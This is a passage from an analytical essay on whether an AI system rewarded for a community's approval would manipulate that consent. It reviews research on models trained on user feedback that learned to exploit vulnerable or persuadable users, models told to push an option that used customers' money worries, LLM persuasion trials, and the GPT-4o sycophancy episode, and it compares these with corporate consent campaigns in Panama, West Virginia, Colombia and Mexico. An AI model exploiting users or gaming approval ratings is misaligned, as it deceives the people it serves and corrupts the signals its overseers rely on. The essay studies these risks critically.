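To find out why, the researchers changed action advice step by step until it resembled therapy talk. Telling the model that it was a therapist was enough to stop harm from increasing with model size. The results came close to those for therapy talk only when the researchers also removed differences in how the two groups of users wrote. Larger models seem to be better both at heeding an explicit sign that someone is vulnerable and at noticing and exploiting an unstated wish for approval. A designer could label the steward a carer, but the steward would learn most of what it knew about the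 islanders from how they talked.

Encouragingly, harmful answers were not the only way to earn a high reward. In the two advice settings, simulated users also liked it when the model asked them questions. In therapy talk, larger models often earned high ratings with fairly safe replies, which supports the view that good service can compete with manipulation. Two models without safety training did much worse there than safety-trained models of the same size, so the protection came from safety training and not from size alone. However, it was hard to tell before training how well a model was protected. Three of the Qwen models at first treated the two groups of users alike, but one of them ended up exploiting persuadable users more than the smallest models did.

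All 11 models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, and no one appears to have published a repeat of either training experiment on a leading current model. The closest evidence comes from models that were instructed to pursue a goal. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded which of two options each of 15 models recommended to a customer, then told the model to promote the other one. In one case, an airline customer short of money asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without a goal, the assistant recommended the refund in all 20 samples. When told to promote the voucher, it cited the customer's lack of money as a reason to take the voucher.

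Of the 15 models, 14 followed such goals, and 12 used a customer's distress or money trouble to do so. Among the nine open models, the rate of exploitation was 10.4 percentage points higher for customers who mentioned money trouble than for those who said money was no problem. Customers who admitted that they understood little fared slightly better than those who claimed some knowledge, so models do not exploit every weakness. With a plain instruction, the nine models pushed the chosen option in 54.1% of replies. The rate rose to 69.3% when the instruction also offered 100 points for success and told them to consider what the customer believed, wanted and feared.

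OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol was the exception, pushing the option in at most 2.1% of replies under any instruction. A current model can evidently refuse requests to exploit people. It might not keep refusing after months of training on their approval, since Williams and colleagues' model also behaved well before its training.

Passing one test is limited reassurance, because *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) found that models that manipulate more than others on one task do not necessarily do so on another. Larger models are also not reliably better at manipulation. In a voting test in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), every model succeeded more than half of the time, but the 36-billion-parameter Seed-OSS succeeded 91.7% of the time and the larger GPT-5.2 succeeded 65.3% of the time.

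### Audiences that do not confer

El and Zou's 20 voters never spoke to one another, and Williams and colleagues' users each rated the model alone. A community would normally discuss whether to consent, and a neighbour might point out what the steward had left out.

*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) describes a simulation in which between 18 and 42 language-model agents posted, commented and shared for ten rounds while the most-followed agent argued for a policy. In the four more loosely connected networks, 69–83% of the agents moved noticeably towards the persuader's view, compared with only 22–52% in the most tightly connected network. When a second persuader argued the other side, the group's average view ended up close to the view the underlying model would have produced without any discussion.

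The evidence that a close-knit island with a vocal opposition can resist its steward is thin. The researchers tested only one tightly connected network, used copies of one model as the agents in each run, and did not compare the agents with people. Nobody had trained the persuader on its audience's approval either. Anyone who plans to monitor a community by reading the minutes of its meetings should still worry that minutes can miss changes of opinion. Agents openly reversed their position in only 0.18% of their messages, but the researchers' repeated questions showed much more movement in their views.

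Language models may also be poor stand-ins for people. *To Manipulate or Not* (2026) cites a study of conversations between people and a model in which the model's opinions could shift more than the person's. If simulated users are easier to sway than islanders, the experiments exaggerate how much manipulation increases the steward's reward. The experiments could also understate this effect, since a simulated user has no loneliness or grief for the steward to exploit.

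The choice of model to simulate the user can greatly change an agent's score. In *MIMESIS* (2026), a study of simulated users, an untrained agent scored 57.54 on a persuasion task when GPT-5.6 played the user. It scored 0 with Claude Opus 5, because Claude refused to play the part. In a task called Telepathy, the same change of user cut the agent's score from 43.90 to 24.39.

None of the simulated users in the two training experiments underwent a lasting change in what they wanted. Williams and colleagues therefore call the behavior they observed "feedback gaming", because their model exploited flaws in how users rate answers. They reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes, such as to people's values. A user who wrongly believes that a table is booked has an altered preference state in the broad sense that includes beliefs, but will discover the truth at the restaurant. The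 steward's campaign for the archive would have to change the islanders' values in a way that lasted for years. An earlier simulation of recommender systems did include users whose preferences shifted, but it did not involve conversation or a community.

The campaign would also require the steward to accept a bad year for the sake of later ones. Williams and colleagues rewarded their model over one or two turns of conversation. They tried up to ten, but the training became unstable and produced no more harm than the short version. Ten turns take far less time than the three years the campaign needs to succeed.

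## Studies of people: group approval, persuasion and reliance on AI

No one has given an AI three years to win a real community's consent. The systems most similar to the island's steward are two that DeepMind trained to earn the approval of groups of people. One divides money and the other writes statements.

### A rule that wins votes

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, trained a system to share out money in a way that players would vote for. In each round, four online players decide how many of their coins to keep and how many to put into a common fund, which grows by 60% before the system divides it. One player gets 10 coins a round, and the other three each get the same amount, between 2 and 10. After ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival rule, the players vote on which rule to use in some final paid rounds.

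The AI's rule won 66.2% of the votes against equal shares for everyone, and 60.8% against a rule that gave players 1.6 times what they put in. It won 54.5% against its strongest rival, which paid people according to the fraction of their own coins they contributed. The AI's rule was similar to that one, but it returned almost nothing to players who put in less than about half of their coins. The first three experiments involved 4,776 people. In a fourth, 61 people practised for about an hour and then divided the money themselves, earning £2 for every vote they won. Of 244 new players, 62.4% preferred the AI's divisions to the human ones.

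During training, this system had no way to gain by changing what people wanted. It practised on simulated players who imitated the behaviour of earlier participants and voted by a fixed formula:

P(vote for A) = Φ(payout under A − payout under B).

Each payout is measured relative to the player's starting coins, and Φ turns the difference into a probability. A rule could change how much the simulated players contributed, but nothing could make them content with less. The path through the preference state in the causal diagram was therefore missing. The system also could not use language to persuade players or remember individual players. The experiments with real people compared their votes and contributions, but did not track whether playing ten rounds under a rule changed anyone's idea of a fair share.

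Koster and colleagues trained a second system on simulated players who cared only about their own earnings. When starting coins were unequal, it favoured the three poorer players and ignored the rich one, as might be expected of a system rewarded for votes. The rich player soon stopped contributing, everyone had less to share, and 57.2% of 736 people preferred the original system. The other players needed the rich player's contributions, but an island minority might have no such leverage over the steward. Koster and colleagues accept that their method could favour a majority at a minority's expense, and they suggest building protection for minorities into the training objective.

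Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh (2022), in *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, object to calling any of this democratic. To them it is experimental economics combined with machine learning. Democracy, they argue, requires more than finding the most popular policy. It also needs leadership, organisations that represent different groups, and deliberation, in which people may change their preferences as they argue. They doubt that adding up preferences can allow for that. The criticism is fair, and it poses a problem for the steward's designer. Fixed preferences kept the system from gaining by influencing people, but they also made the system a poor model of a community making up its mind.

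### Statements that a group endorses

The second system works with language, and people's views did change. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas and designed to maximise a group's approval of the statements it writes. Small groups, usually of five, consider a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and each member writes an opinion in private. One language model drafts many possible group statements, a second predicts how each member would rank them, and the machine returns the statements that would win a vote based on those predictions. The members rank these statements and criticise the top one, and the machine then writes revised versions for them to rank.

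In all, 5,734 people took part. In 75 groups, one member acted as mediator and wrote statements to compete with the machine's, after some training and with the promise of a bonus. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, at about 126 words to the mediators' 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly when the analysis corrected for length. The mediators were amateurs, so we can't infer that the machine would beat an elder with forty years' experience of settling disputes.

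Groups also became less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of members on each side of a question, which grew by about eight percentage points on average. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. When another 372 people only read and rated one another's opinions, agreement did not change. In a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60% to 75% and support for easier entry for asylum seekers rose from 39% to 51%, but views on Brexit did not change.

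The machine could in principle have benefited from such changes. Its second model learned from ratings that people gave after reading a statement. If some wordings changed readers' minds on the spot and were rated higher as a result, the model could have learned to favour them without anyone intending it. But any such gain had to come quickly, because the machine chose each statement for its own predicted ranking and did not use one round to make the group easier to please in the next. It also gained nothing from one side winning rather than the other, whereas the steward would receive more reward from the archive than from the classes once people had come to support it.

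To check for steering, Tessler and colleagues measured whether each group's statements leaned to one side. They found no reliable link between that lean and the direction in which people's views moved. They also found similar convergence in rounds where the human mediator's statement had won, so private mediation in general may be the cause. These findings are decent evidence against a crude political bias, but weaker evidence against subtler influence, because a statement can favor neither side and still leave out the best objection to the compromise.

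The machine's statements reflected minority opinions as well as the majority's. Minorities made up 29% of the groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 after the round of criticism. People's own views still moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority, so a minority's opinions could gain weight in the statements while losing support in the group.

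Sætra returned to the subject in *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM. He does not think that people who each interact separately with a machine are deliberating. He points out that Tessler and colleagues did not measure whether participants came to respect or trust one another, so the machine may have produced only an "illusion of consensus". He also worries that people will examine a statement less carefully if they believe the machine is neutral. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reviews several later critics, including Volpe and Palomo Hernández, and finds a common complaint that endorsement is not enough to measure the quality of deliberation. Participants must also be able to trace how the system used their contributions and contest the result.

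Tessler and colleagues have a partial answer. A group statement can record a disagreement, and people may endorse it because they think the process was fair. That kind of endorsement is enough for some purposes, but it would not be enough for the vote on the archive, where the island has to know whether its members want the plan or only accept the statement as an accurate record of the discussion.

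A follow-up essay, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, warns that with larger groups, a machine that aims for endorsement might produce short, bland statements, and that nobody could easily check whether a summary of 1,000 opinions had invented some of them. The essay proposes dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten and merging the results in stages, so that people can inspect each stage. This would help, though the island's five meetings of 20 showed that whoever assigns the seats can change the outcome. The essay also warns that language models may predict preferences less accurately for people most at ease in non-standard English or another language. On the island, these would often be the speakers the programme is meant to serve.

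### How far one conversation moves people

Neither of those systems was trying to change anyone's mind. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in Science, is the largest source of evidence on what happens when an AI does try. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK each talked with one of 19 language models. The researchers told the model which side to take on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after, and a control group had no persuasive conversation.

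The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 moved people by 11.76 points and GPT-4.5 moved them by 10.51. Talking to a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. A month after the first experiment, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained, or roughly four points of the original ten.

If the steward could shift the islanders' ratings by as much as these experiments did, one conversation would raise the archive's rating from 20 to about 30, and a month later it would be near 24. The campaign in the formal examples raised it to 90, far more than anything in these experiments. A steward with only the influence seen in these experiments would do better to support the classes. The results fit the quieter possibility much better, in which the steward teaches well and also makes remarks that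 leave people a little fonder of it.

Training can make a chatbot more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each possible reply would change a person's mind, then had the chatbot draft at least 12 replies at every turn and send the one predicted to persuade most. This raised the effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the much larger GPT-4o of August 2024. Models that commercial developers had already trained heavily gained only 0.63 points on average. Training models to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations had no reliable effect, although imitating winning statements had gained votes in El and Zou's simulated elections.

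The most effective instruction told the model to give people facts and evidence, which produced 27% more persuasion than telling it only to be as persuasive as it could. Some techniques borrowed from psychology did worse than this basic instruction to persuade, including moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values. Across the instructions, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But the researchers checked 466,769 claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

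This does not prove that people were persuaded because the claims were false. A model that has to supply 25 claims in nine minutes may just run out of good ones. A reward for changing minds would favour the longer list in either case, so the distinction hardly matters for the steward.

Giving models information about people, such as their initial opinions, their reasons for them, age and party, added a surprisingly small 0.43 points on average. This is compatible with the training experiments on simulated users, where a chatbot used personal notes to pick out the 2% it could exploit. The average effect can be small even when a few people are strongly affected.

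Newer models have done even better, against stronger opponents. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people, using models that included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The models competed against members of the public, the top tenth of entrants in a persuasion tournament, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

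| Human persuaders | Shift compared with a neutral chat | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top tournament entrants | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

In the coaching, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they used more facts but did not become reliably more persuasive. The debaters had averaged 54 words a reply and taken about a minute and a half to write each one, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the AI was limited to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters.

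In the last experiment, the AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. Among people who initially opposed a position, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to humans. If the island's 54 opponents of the archive responded in the same way, about 26 would change sides, and the steward needs only five. Some of the 48% would probably have changed sides anyway, and others might change back before the vote, but the steward would still have a wide margin.

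Opinions about candidates seem harder to shift than opinions about policies, at least in the United States. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Hause Lin and colleagues, Nature, 2025) reports experiments during three national election campaigns. In the United States, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, opposition voters shifted by around ten points. These chatbots also relied mainly on facts and evidence, and in all three countries the ones arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims.

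### Are people hard to persuade?

In his 2020 book *Not Born Yesterday*, the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that people are much less gullible than we tend to think. They check what they hear against what they already believe, look for reasons, and consider whether the speaker is competent and means them well. Propaganda and political advertising have mostly failed to change minds on a large scale, and on Mercier's account people err more often by rejecting good information than by accepting bad information.

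The trials support much of this. Facts persuaded people better than psychological techniques did, as we would expect if people weigh reasons. More than half of the measured effect disappeared within a month. Voters who had spent a year hearing about Trump and Harris barely changed their views.

Still, ten points from nine minutes of typing is a large effect compared with those of the campaigns Mercier had in mind. His argument also depends on people being able to check what they are told. An islander can check how many children speak the language by walking past the school, but would find it much harder to check how other communities' archives have fared. A reader who receives 25 claims of the second kind in a few minutes is unlikely to follow up more than one or two. Vigilance also includes judging the source, and people have had less practice at suspecting an AI assistant they use for everyday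 help than at suspecting politicians and salesmen.

The experiments may overstate how persuasive the AI would be, because researchers recruited people and paid them to take part. However, participants in the 2025 trials could leave after two exchanges and still receive their basic fee, and they stayed for seven on average. The experiments may also understate the AI's persuasiveness, since each participant had only a conversation or two, while a steward would have hundreds. The effects might add up, or people might grow tired of hearing about the archive. Which of these happens matters more to the island than a more precise estimate of the effect of a single chat.

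### Suggestions that nobody argues for

An AI can also change a culture without arguing for anything. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2025), Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha asked 118 people from India and the United States to write on topics connected with their own culture, with or without an AI that suggested how to continue as they typed. The suggestions saved the Americans more effort than the Indians. They also moved the Indian participants' writing towards Western styles, affecting both what they described and how they described it.

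The drift in this experiment came from the model's default way of finishing sentences, not from any reward for making Indians write like Americans. Even without an incentive to influence islanders, a steward that helped them write stories could pull their sentences towards those of the mainland because it had learned from far more mainland text.

An approval score would be unlikely to correct the drift, and might reward it. People who use suggestions save time and may well be grateful, while the loss is spread over thousands of small choices that nobody remembers. In an earlier experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, writing with an opinionated language model shifted the opinions in what people wrote. If the steward helps islanders fill in the comments box on its own annual survey, it will influence the consent signal quite directly. But these experiments measured texts written during a study,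 so we can't conclude from them whether people keep writing in the new style once the suggestions stop, or whether a community proud of its storytelling would tolerate the suggestions for long.

### What users rate highly

Millions of people already rate AI systems every week, and one developer has studied what those ratings favour. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated classifiers to study 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", the potential for a conversation to lead someone to false beliefs about reality, value judgements that are not their own, or actions that do not fit their values.

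In one of their examples, which is close to the subject of consent, a person is deciding whether to support a local project that would clear a forest. An AI might convince them that the forest is worthless scrub, press them into ranking economic needs above a forest they care about, or draft a public comment for them that doesn't express what they think. In the last case the person still knows the facts and their own values, but the consultation records a view they don't hold.

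The potential for severe distortion of reality was rare, appearing in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Anthropic's own summary puts the severe rate at about 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild cases were far more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70. Rates were higher for the subjects a steward would mostly deal with. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential, as did about 5% of those about society and culture, compared with less than 1% for software development.

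Sharma and colleagues applied the same classifiers to more than 500,000 conversations that Claude's users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The finding most relevant to the steward is that conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. This held for beliefs, value judgements and actions.

Ratings fell when people noticed that something had gone wrong. Some users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted, then came back to say they regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". Thumbs-up rates were well below average where there were signs that people had acted against their values or adopted judgements that were not theirs. The rates stayed above average where people had taken on a false belief, presumably because they did not know it was false. Asking the islanders again a few months later might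 therefore reveal that they regret closing the classes, but it would not reveal that they did so because of a false belief they still hold.

Limits in the evidence make the case less damning than it first seems. The classifiers detect the potential for harm. Signs of actual harm were rarer, appearing in 0.048% of conversations for beliefs and 0.018% for actions, though these figures are probably underestimates because people seldom return to report a regret. Users who leave ratings are not typical, and no one knows how they would have rated a more careful answer. They may have liked those conversations because the subject was personal and Claude was kind.

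Anthropic stresses that users actively sought Claude's guidance and were not passive victims of manipulation. They asked what to do, whether they were in the right and what to write, and Claude complied. Some may sincerely want to hand over decisions. This offers little reassurance about an agent rewarded for consent, because going along with such requests is an easy way to earn approval and requires no scheming.

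Instead of training on raw ratings, developers usually train a preference model, which learns to predict which answers people favour, and use its scores as the reward. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to value helpful, honest and harmless answers, using 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. Choosing the answers it scored highest did not much change how common such replies were. So the preference model mostly lacked the bias towards disempowering replies that raw ratings seemed to have, but it was not biased against them either.

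The study also found a kind of reliance that the steward might encourage. In about 1 conversation in 2,500, users seemed unable to manage daily life without Claude. Some worried about hitting their message limit, and some dismissed therapy or family as useless. These users feel that they cannot do without Claude, whereas dependent islanders really would be worse off without the steward. The direction of cause is also unclear, because about a quarter of users with at least moderate reliance had no working support from other people, and some may have turned to Claude for that reason.

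### When ratings entered the reward

Making such ratings part of the reward can lead a model to flatter its users. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o trained this way on 25 April 2025, and users soon complained that the model praised everything they said, including plainly bad ideas. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later and published an explanation on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

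OpenAI said the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and it noted that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, we can't attribute the whole episode to the ratings. But it happened in a leading company's commercial product, and it is what we would expect from the experiments with simulated users.

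How OpenAI decided to release the update is just as relevant to the steward. The model did well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users, but some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release was aimed at sycophancy, and it went with the favourable numbers. An island council in the same position would see its approval score rise while an elder was uneasy.

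The flattery was also clumsy, and hundreds of millions of people could notice it and compare examples online. An island has only 100 adults and one steward. If the steward became a little more agreeable each month, nobody would have last year's version to compare it with.

### One adviser for a whole community

Nearly all of this evidence is about individuals, or small groups of strangers who never met. Some findings apply to a community more than others do, and the size of the effect depends partly on how the community counts consent.

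An adviser that everyone consults can move an average rating more than ordinary bad advice does, even if it shifts each person only slightly. Suppose each of the 100 islanders asks a different relative about the archive. Some relatives exaggerate its merits and others its faults, so much of the error cancels out. If all 100 ask the steward instead, and it leaves each of them four points more favourable, the average rises by four points. No islander would notice the change, and no single rating would look strange to an auditor. In a majority vote, the same shift might change nothing if most people feel strongly, or decide the outcome if several are nearly undecided.

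Conversation among neighbours could weaken or strengthen the AI's influence. In the persuasion trials, nobody was there to answer the AI. On the island, an elder who spoke up at a meeting might undo much of its persuasion, as a second persuader did in the simulation with language-model agents. But islanders whom the steward has convinced will also repeat its arguments to people who never use it, and those people won't be suspicious of a cousin's argument in the way they might be of a machine's.

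Tessler and colleagues' citizens' assembly suggests what a shared adviser might do. The groups discussed the same nine questions separately, and there was some evidence that they moved in the same direction on five. Tessler and colleagues take this as a sign that deliberation helped people find shared views, and their checks for bias support this interpretation. A community that saw the same pattern after a year with its steward could not assume that deliberation was the cause, because a steward with a stake in the answer would also produce that pattern.

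The participants also differed from the islanders. Most were British or American adults recruited online, discussing national politics or playing for small sums. An Indigenous community may have good historical reasons to distrust outsiders who offer help, and it has institutions that a group of five strangers lacks. Its members also know far more about their own language than the average Briton knows about asylum policy. Knowledge gave some protection in the 2026 trials, where the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. But a fluent speaker may not know whether the archive's files will still open in thirty years, and the steward could be the only one on the island they can ask.

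## What happened when companies needed communities to say yes

Companies that want a community's permission for a mine, a wind farm or a carbon project have had an incentive like the steward's for decades. They also deal with real communities, which have their own leaders, meetings and memories of earlier outsiders. Their record is the best evidence available of how an outsider with a stake in the answer behaves when a whole community has to decide, although none of it is experimental and much of it comes from campaigners and lawsuits.

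### A mine with "strong community support"

Cerro Colorado, in western Panama, is one of the world's largest known copper deposits. It lies in the homeland of the Ngäbe-Buglé, a mainly farming people. By the late 1990s the Canadian company Tiomin Resources held the rights to it through a subsidiary. According to *Community consultation in Mining*, an article from the Indigenous rights organisation Cultural Survival, the Ngäbe-Buglé heard of Tiomin's plans only after the concession was signed. Two later laws required Indigenous authorities' approval for commercial mining on such land, but neither applied to the existing agreement.

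Neither law therefore required Tiomin to get the community's consent, but the company wanted it. It repeatedly told its shareholders that the mine had "strong community support". A senior executive described the consultation as a "PR exercise" and said active support would make it hard for other groups to cause the project trouble.

The company framed the question as how to mine rather than whether to, asking people for their views on jobs and some aspects of the mine's operation. It was also selective about the information it shared. Most of what the communities knew about the likely damage came from the company, and the few documents it supplied were not accessible in the local language. The Ngäbe-Buglé's representatives at the talks generally came from local bodies under government control, while traditional leaders had lost much of their say.

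Few of the Ngäbe-Buglé seem to have changed their minds. Their congress, which meets every three years, had opposed the mine at every meeting since 1981, and Tiomin's own study in 1997 found that the people still opposed it. Tiomin had more control over what its shareholders heard about the Ngäbe-Buglé than over what they thought. If the steward collected and reported its own ratings, its designer would be in the same position as Tiomin's shareholders.

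Tiomin said it would not go ahead against significant local opposition. Nobody found out at the time whether it meant this, because a fall in the copper price froze the project in May 1998. Cultural Survival's account draws partly on interviews for a bachelor's thesis and does not name the executive, but the company's own study alone casts doubt on what it told shareholders.

### Coal and identity in West Virginia

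The clearest case of persuasion comes from West Virginia's coal industry, which had been in place for generations. *Community Economic Identity* (Bell and York, 2010) examines how coal companies there kept public support while the number of mining jobs fell. They did much of this through Friends of Coal, which Bell and York call a front group posing as a grassroots movement. The group tried to be visible throughout daily life and borrowed cultural icons that appealed to local ideals of manhood. Its message was that coal was the centre of the state's economy and identity.

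The timing fits the island calculation, in which campaigning becomes worthwhile sooner when honest work wins less approval. An industry that offers fewer jobs each year has less to win approval with, so it gains more by working on its image. A steward in the same position could draw on every song and story in the archive for its campaign.

Bell and York analysed the campaign's content and drew on field research, which is good evidence of what the industry tried to do but weaker evidence that the campaign worked. *Coal Country and the Energy Transition*, which draws on focus groups held in 2016, gives some reason to doubt that years of telling residents they were coal people had succeeded. It argues that many people in Appalachian coal communities understood that the industry was declining and thought it important to redefine their identity.

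### Whose signature counts

A carbon project in the Colombian Amazon is closer to the steward's case, because both sides in the dispute wanted to protect the forest. About 2,000 people live in 17 communities along the Pirá Paraná river, and UNESCO recognises their shamans' knowledge as part of humanity's heritage. Masbosques, a non-profit from another part of Colombia, planned to sell carbon credits for keeping the communities' forest standing. On 2 March 2021 it signed a ten-year contract with Jhon Fredy Benjamín as legal representative of the communities' association, although an assembly of their leaders had replaced him ten days earlier.

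Reporters for CLIP, a Latin American centre for investigative journalism, reported both sides' accounts in 2022. Masbosques argued that the interior ministry still recognised Benjamín when he signed, and that the change took effect only on 24 March. Benjamín said the communities knew about the contract beforehand.

Colombia's Constitutional Court settled the case on a different point in *T-248 de 2024* (2024). The association's statutes allowed its representative to sign contracts only to carry out the assembly's decisions, and the court found no sign that the assembly had authorised this contract. So Benjamín could not have consented for the communities even if nobody had replaced him.

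The court concluded that the companies involved had not obtained true consent. It also noted that the law allows a client to revoke this kind of contract, yet Masbosques kept relying on the original signature after the association's current representatives had objected. The judges did not object to carbon projects as such, and they ordered a dialogue in which the communities would decide whether they wanted one and on what terms.

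The contract also did not specify how the parties would divide the income. A 40% share for Soluciones Proambiente, the company that financed the project, appeared only in a separate contract. The Indigenous authorities told CLIP that they had not known about that company's role.

The project's outside auditors did not catch the problem. Citing violence in the area, they did not visit the communities, but met eight leaders in the regional capital and flew over the forest. In their February 2022 report, they still named Benjamín as the representative, eleven months after the ministry had registered his successor.

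By late 2022, at least nine of the 17 communities backed the project. Its supporters counted twelve, while critics said the communities were evenly split. A simple poll might therefore have shown majority support, even though the court later found that the people had never properly consented. The steward's yearly rating could likewise show approval where there was no proper consent.

Other courts have had to decide how much dissent there can be before an agreement is no longer valid. In Brazil, a federal court considered a carbon project by the company Wildlife Works on the land of the Ka'apor people. *Federal court in Brazil rules against Wildlife Works' REDD project* (reddmonitor, 2025) quotes the ruling, which found that opposition from a significant group under a separate council undermined the legitimacy of the consent process. *A major legal win for the Ka'apor People in Brazil* (SOMO)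 reports that the court suspended the project until it was clear who spoke for the Ka'apor, but did not declare it illegal outright.

Both organisations welcomed the decision, but if any sizeable group of opponents can invalidate consent, a willing majority may never be able to give it. A company can exploit a divided community by seeking consent from the friendlier faction, and a faction can also use the division to block what most people want.

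### Asking a different community

A developer that meets opposition in one community can also move its project to another. On the Isthmus of Tehuantepec in southern Mexico, a company called Preneal planned a large wind farm on land where Ikojt and Binnizá people live. Communities told the Coalition for Human Rights in Development that Preneal withheld information and negotiated leases with individual landowners instead of consulting them together. Opponents stopped the project in 2013. According to E-International Relations, the developers moved it to Juchitán and El Espinal, and a new energy law now required a formal consent procedure.

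That procedure began in November 2014 and lasted eight months. *A Bureaucratic Trap* (Dunlap, 2017) examines its layout, its participants and its technical committee's arguments. The committee approved the wind farm on 30 June 2015, although people's questions remained unanswered and many opposed the project. Dunlap describes a repressive atmosphere and concludes that the consultation gave an illusion of dialogue while serving as a marketing platform for development.

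Dunlap had help from local groups and writes as a critic of the project, so a supporter might have described the same meetings differently. But opponents later halted construction for a time, which suggests eight months of consultation had not produced much agreement. On the island, a steward could hold meeting after meeting and report each one as evidence of consent.

If a regulator decides that a project does not affect a community, that community can lose its say before anyone consults it. In Ceará, in north-eastern Brazil, the Anacé people say that the builders of a data centre for TikTok violated their right to consultation. The state's environmental regulator replied that the data centre does not affect Anacé land, according to Diário do Nordeste's *MPF e DPU recomendam adequações ambientais para início de atividades* (2026). The regulator also said that a public hearing had already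 been held with the communities directly affected by a hydrogen development in the same area. The developer, Omnia, said that it complied with the law, would use very little water and was in constant dialogue with local people.

In September 2026, federal prosecutors and public defenders sued to keep the centre from operating until the Anacé had been consulted, TNOnline's *MPF e DPU pedem paralisação de mega data center do TikTok* reported. Roberto Anacé, a leader of the community, told Grist that the project had already separated relatives and caused fights.

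### How a job turns into support

Jobs and services are often the best argument for a project, and a community may reasonably accept damage in return for them. They can also win support from people who would have refused at the start.

Suppose a household makes 100 a year from farming. A mine would pay it 120, but the household values the harm to its river at 30, so the mine would leave it with 90 and it opposes the plan. The mine opens anyway, under an old concession. The river is harmed whether or not the household works at the mine, so it takes the job, which leaves it with 90 instead of 70. After five years the fields are overgrown and the buyers have gone, so farming would bring in only 60 even if the mine closed and the river recovered.

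| When someone asks | Life without the mine | Life with the mine |
|---|---|---|
| Before it opens | 100 | 90 |
| Five years later | 60 | 90 |

The household now supports the mine, although its values haven't changed and the mine is no better than before. A survey would count the household as persuaded. Ordinary wages are enough to cause this, so the company need not have planned it.

No one has measured these quantities in the real cases, but parts of the pattern are visible. Many Ngäbe-Buglé knew the mine would do serious damage but were still torn, because they struggled to find other income that suited their way of life. In West Virginia, loyalty built on the mines remained useful to the industry after many of the jobs had gone.

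On the Pirá Paraná, the money came before the assembly's consent. Masbosques said the first sale of credits brought in about $4 million and nearly a third had already reached ten of the communities. CLIP reported that this cash seemed to have won over several leaders who had opposed the project. One was Jesús León, who had helped bring the lawsuit and then asked the judge to end it.

León gave a different explanation, saying he had realised that people in the communities had needs the leaders' political plans did not cover. Another supporter, the captain of one community, said the state had neglected their schools and health centres. He also said the project gave captains direct access to money for the first time, whereas a rival carbon plan would have left them dependent on the environmental foundation behind it. By taking the payments, these leaders may have avoided depending on the foundation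 but become dependent on another outsider.

The scheme exists to pay people to look after a forest, so the payments themselves were not bribes. The problem was that the money arrived before communities had agreed to the contract. Rejecting the contract would then have meant giving up income they already had, which is harder than turning down an offer.

A company that took the wind or the copper and gave nothing back would be treating people worse, so withholding benefits would not solve the problem. Ramirez, in *Contentious dynamics within the social turbulence*, describes this as a dilemma for wind companies in Mexico, whose payments tend to divide communities. The steward's free lessons and recordings could also divide a community, especially if some families used them much more than others.

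### The villages that refused

A strong incentive to obtain consent does not guarantee success. In the Niyamgiri hills of Odisha, in eastern India, a state mining company and a subsidiary of Vedanta Resources wanted to mine bauxite in about 660 hectares of forest. Vedanta had an alumina refinery nearby. India's environment ministry rejected the plan in 2010 after finding that it would violate forest and environmental laws and the rights of the Dongria Kondh, an Indigenous people of the hills. The state company challenged the decision.

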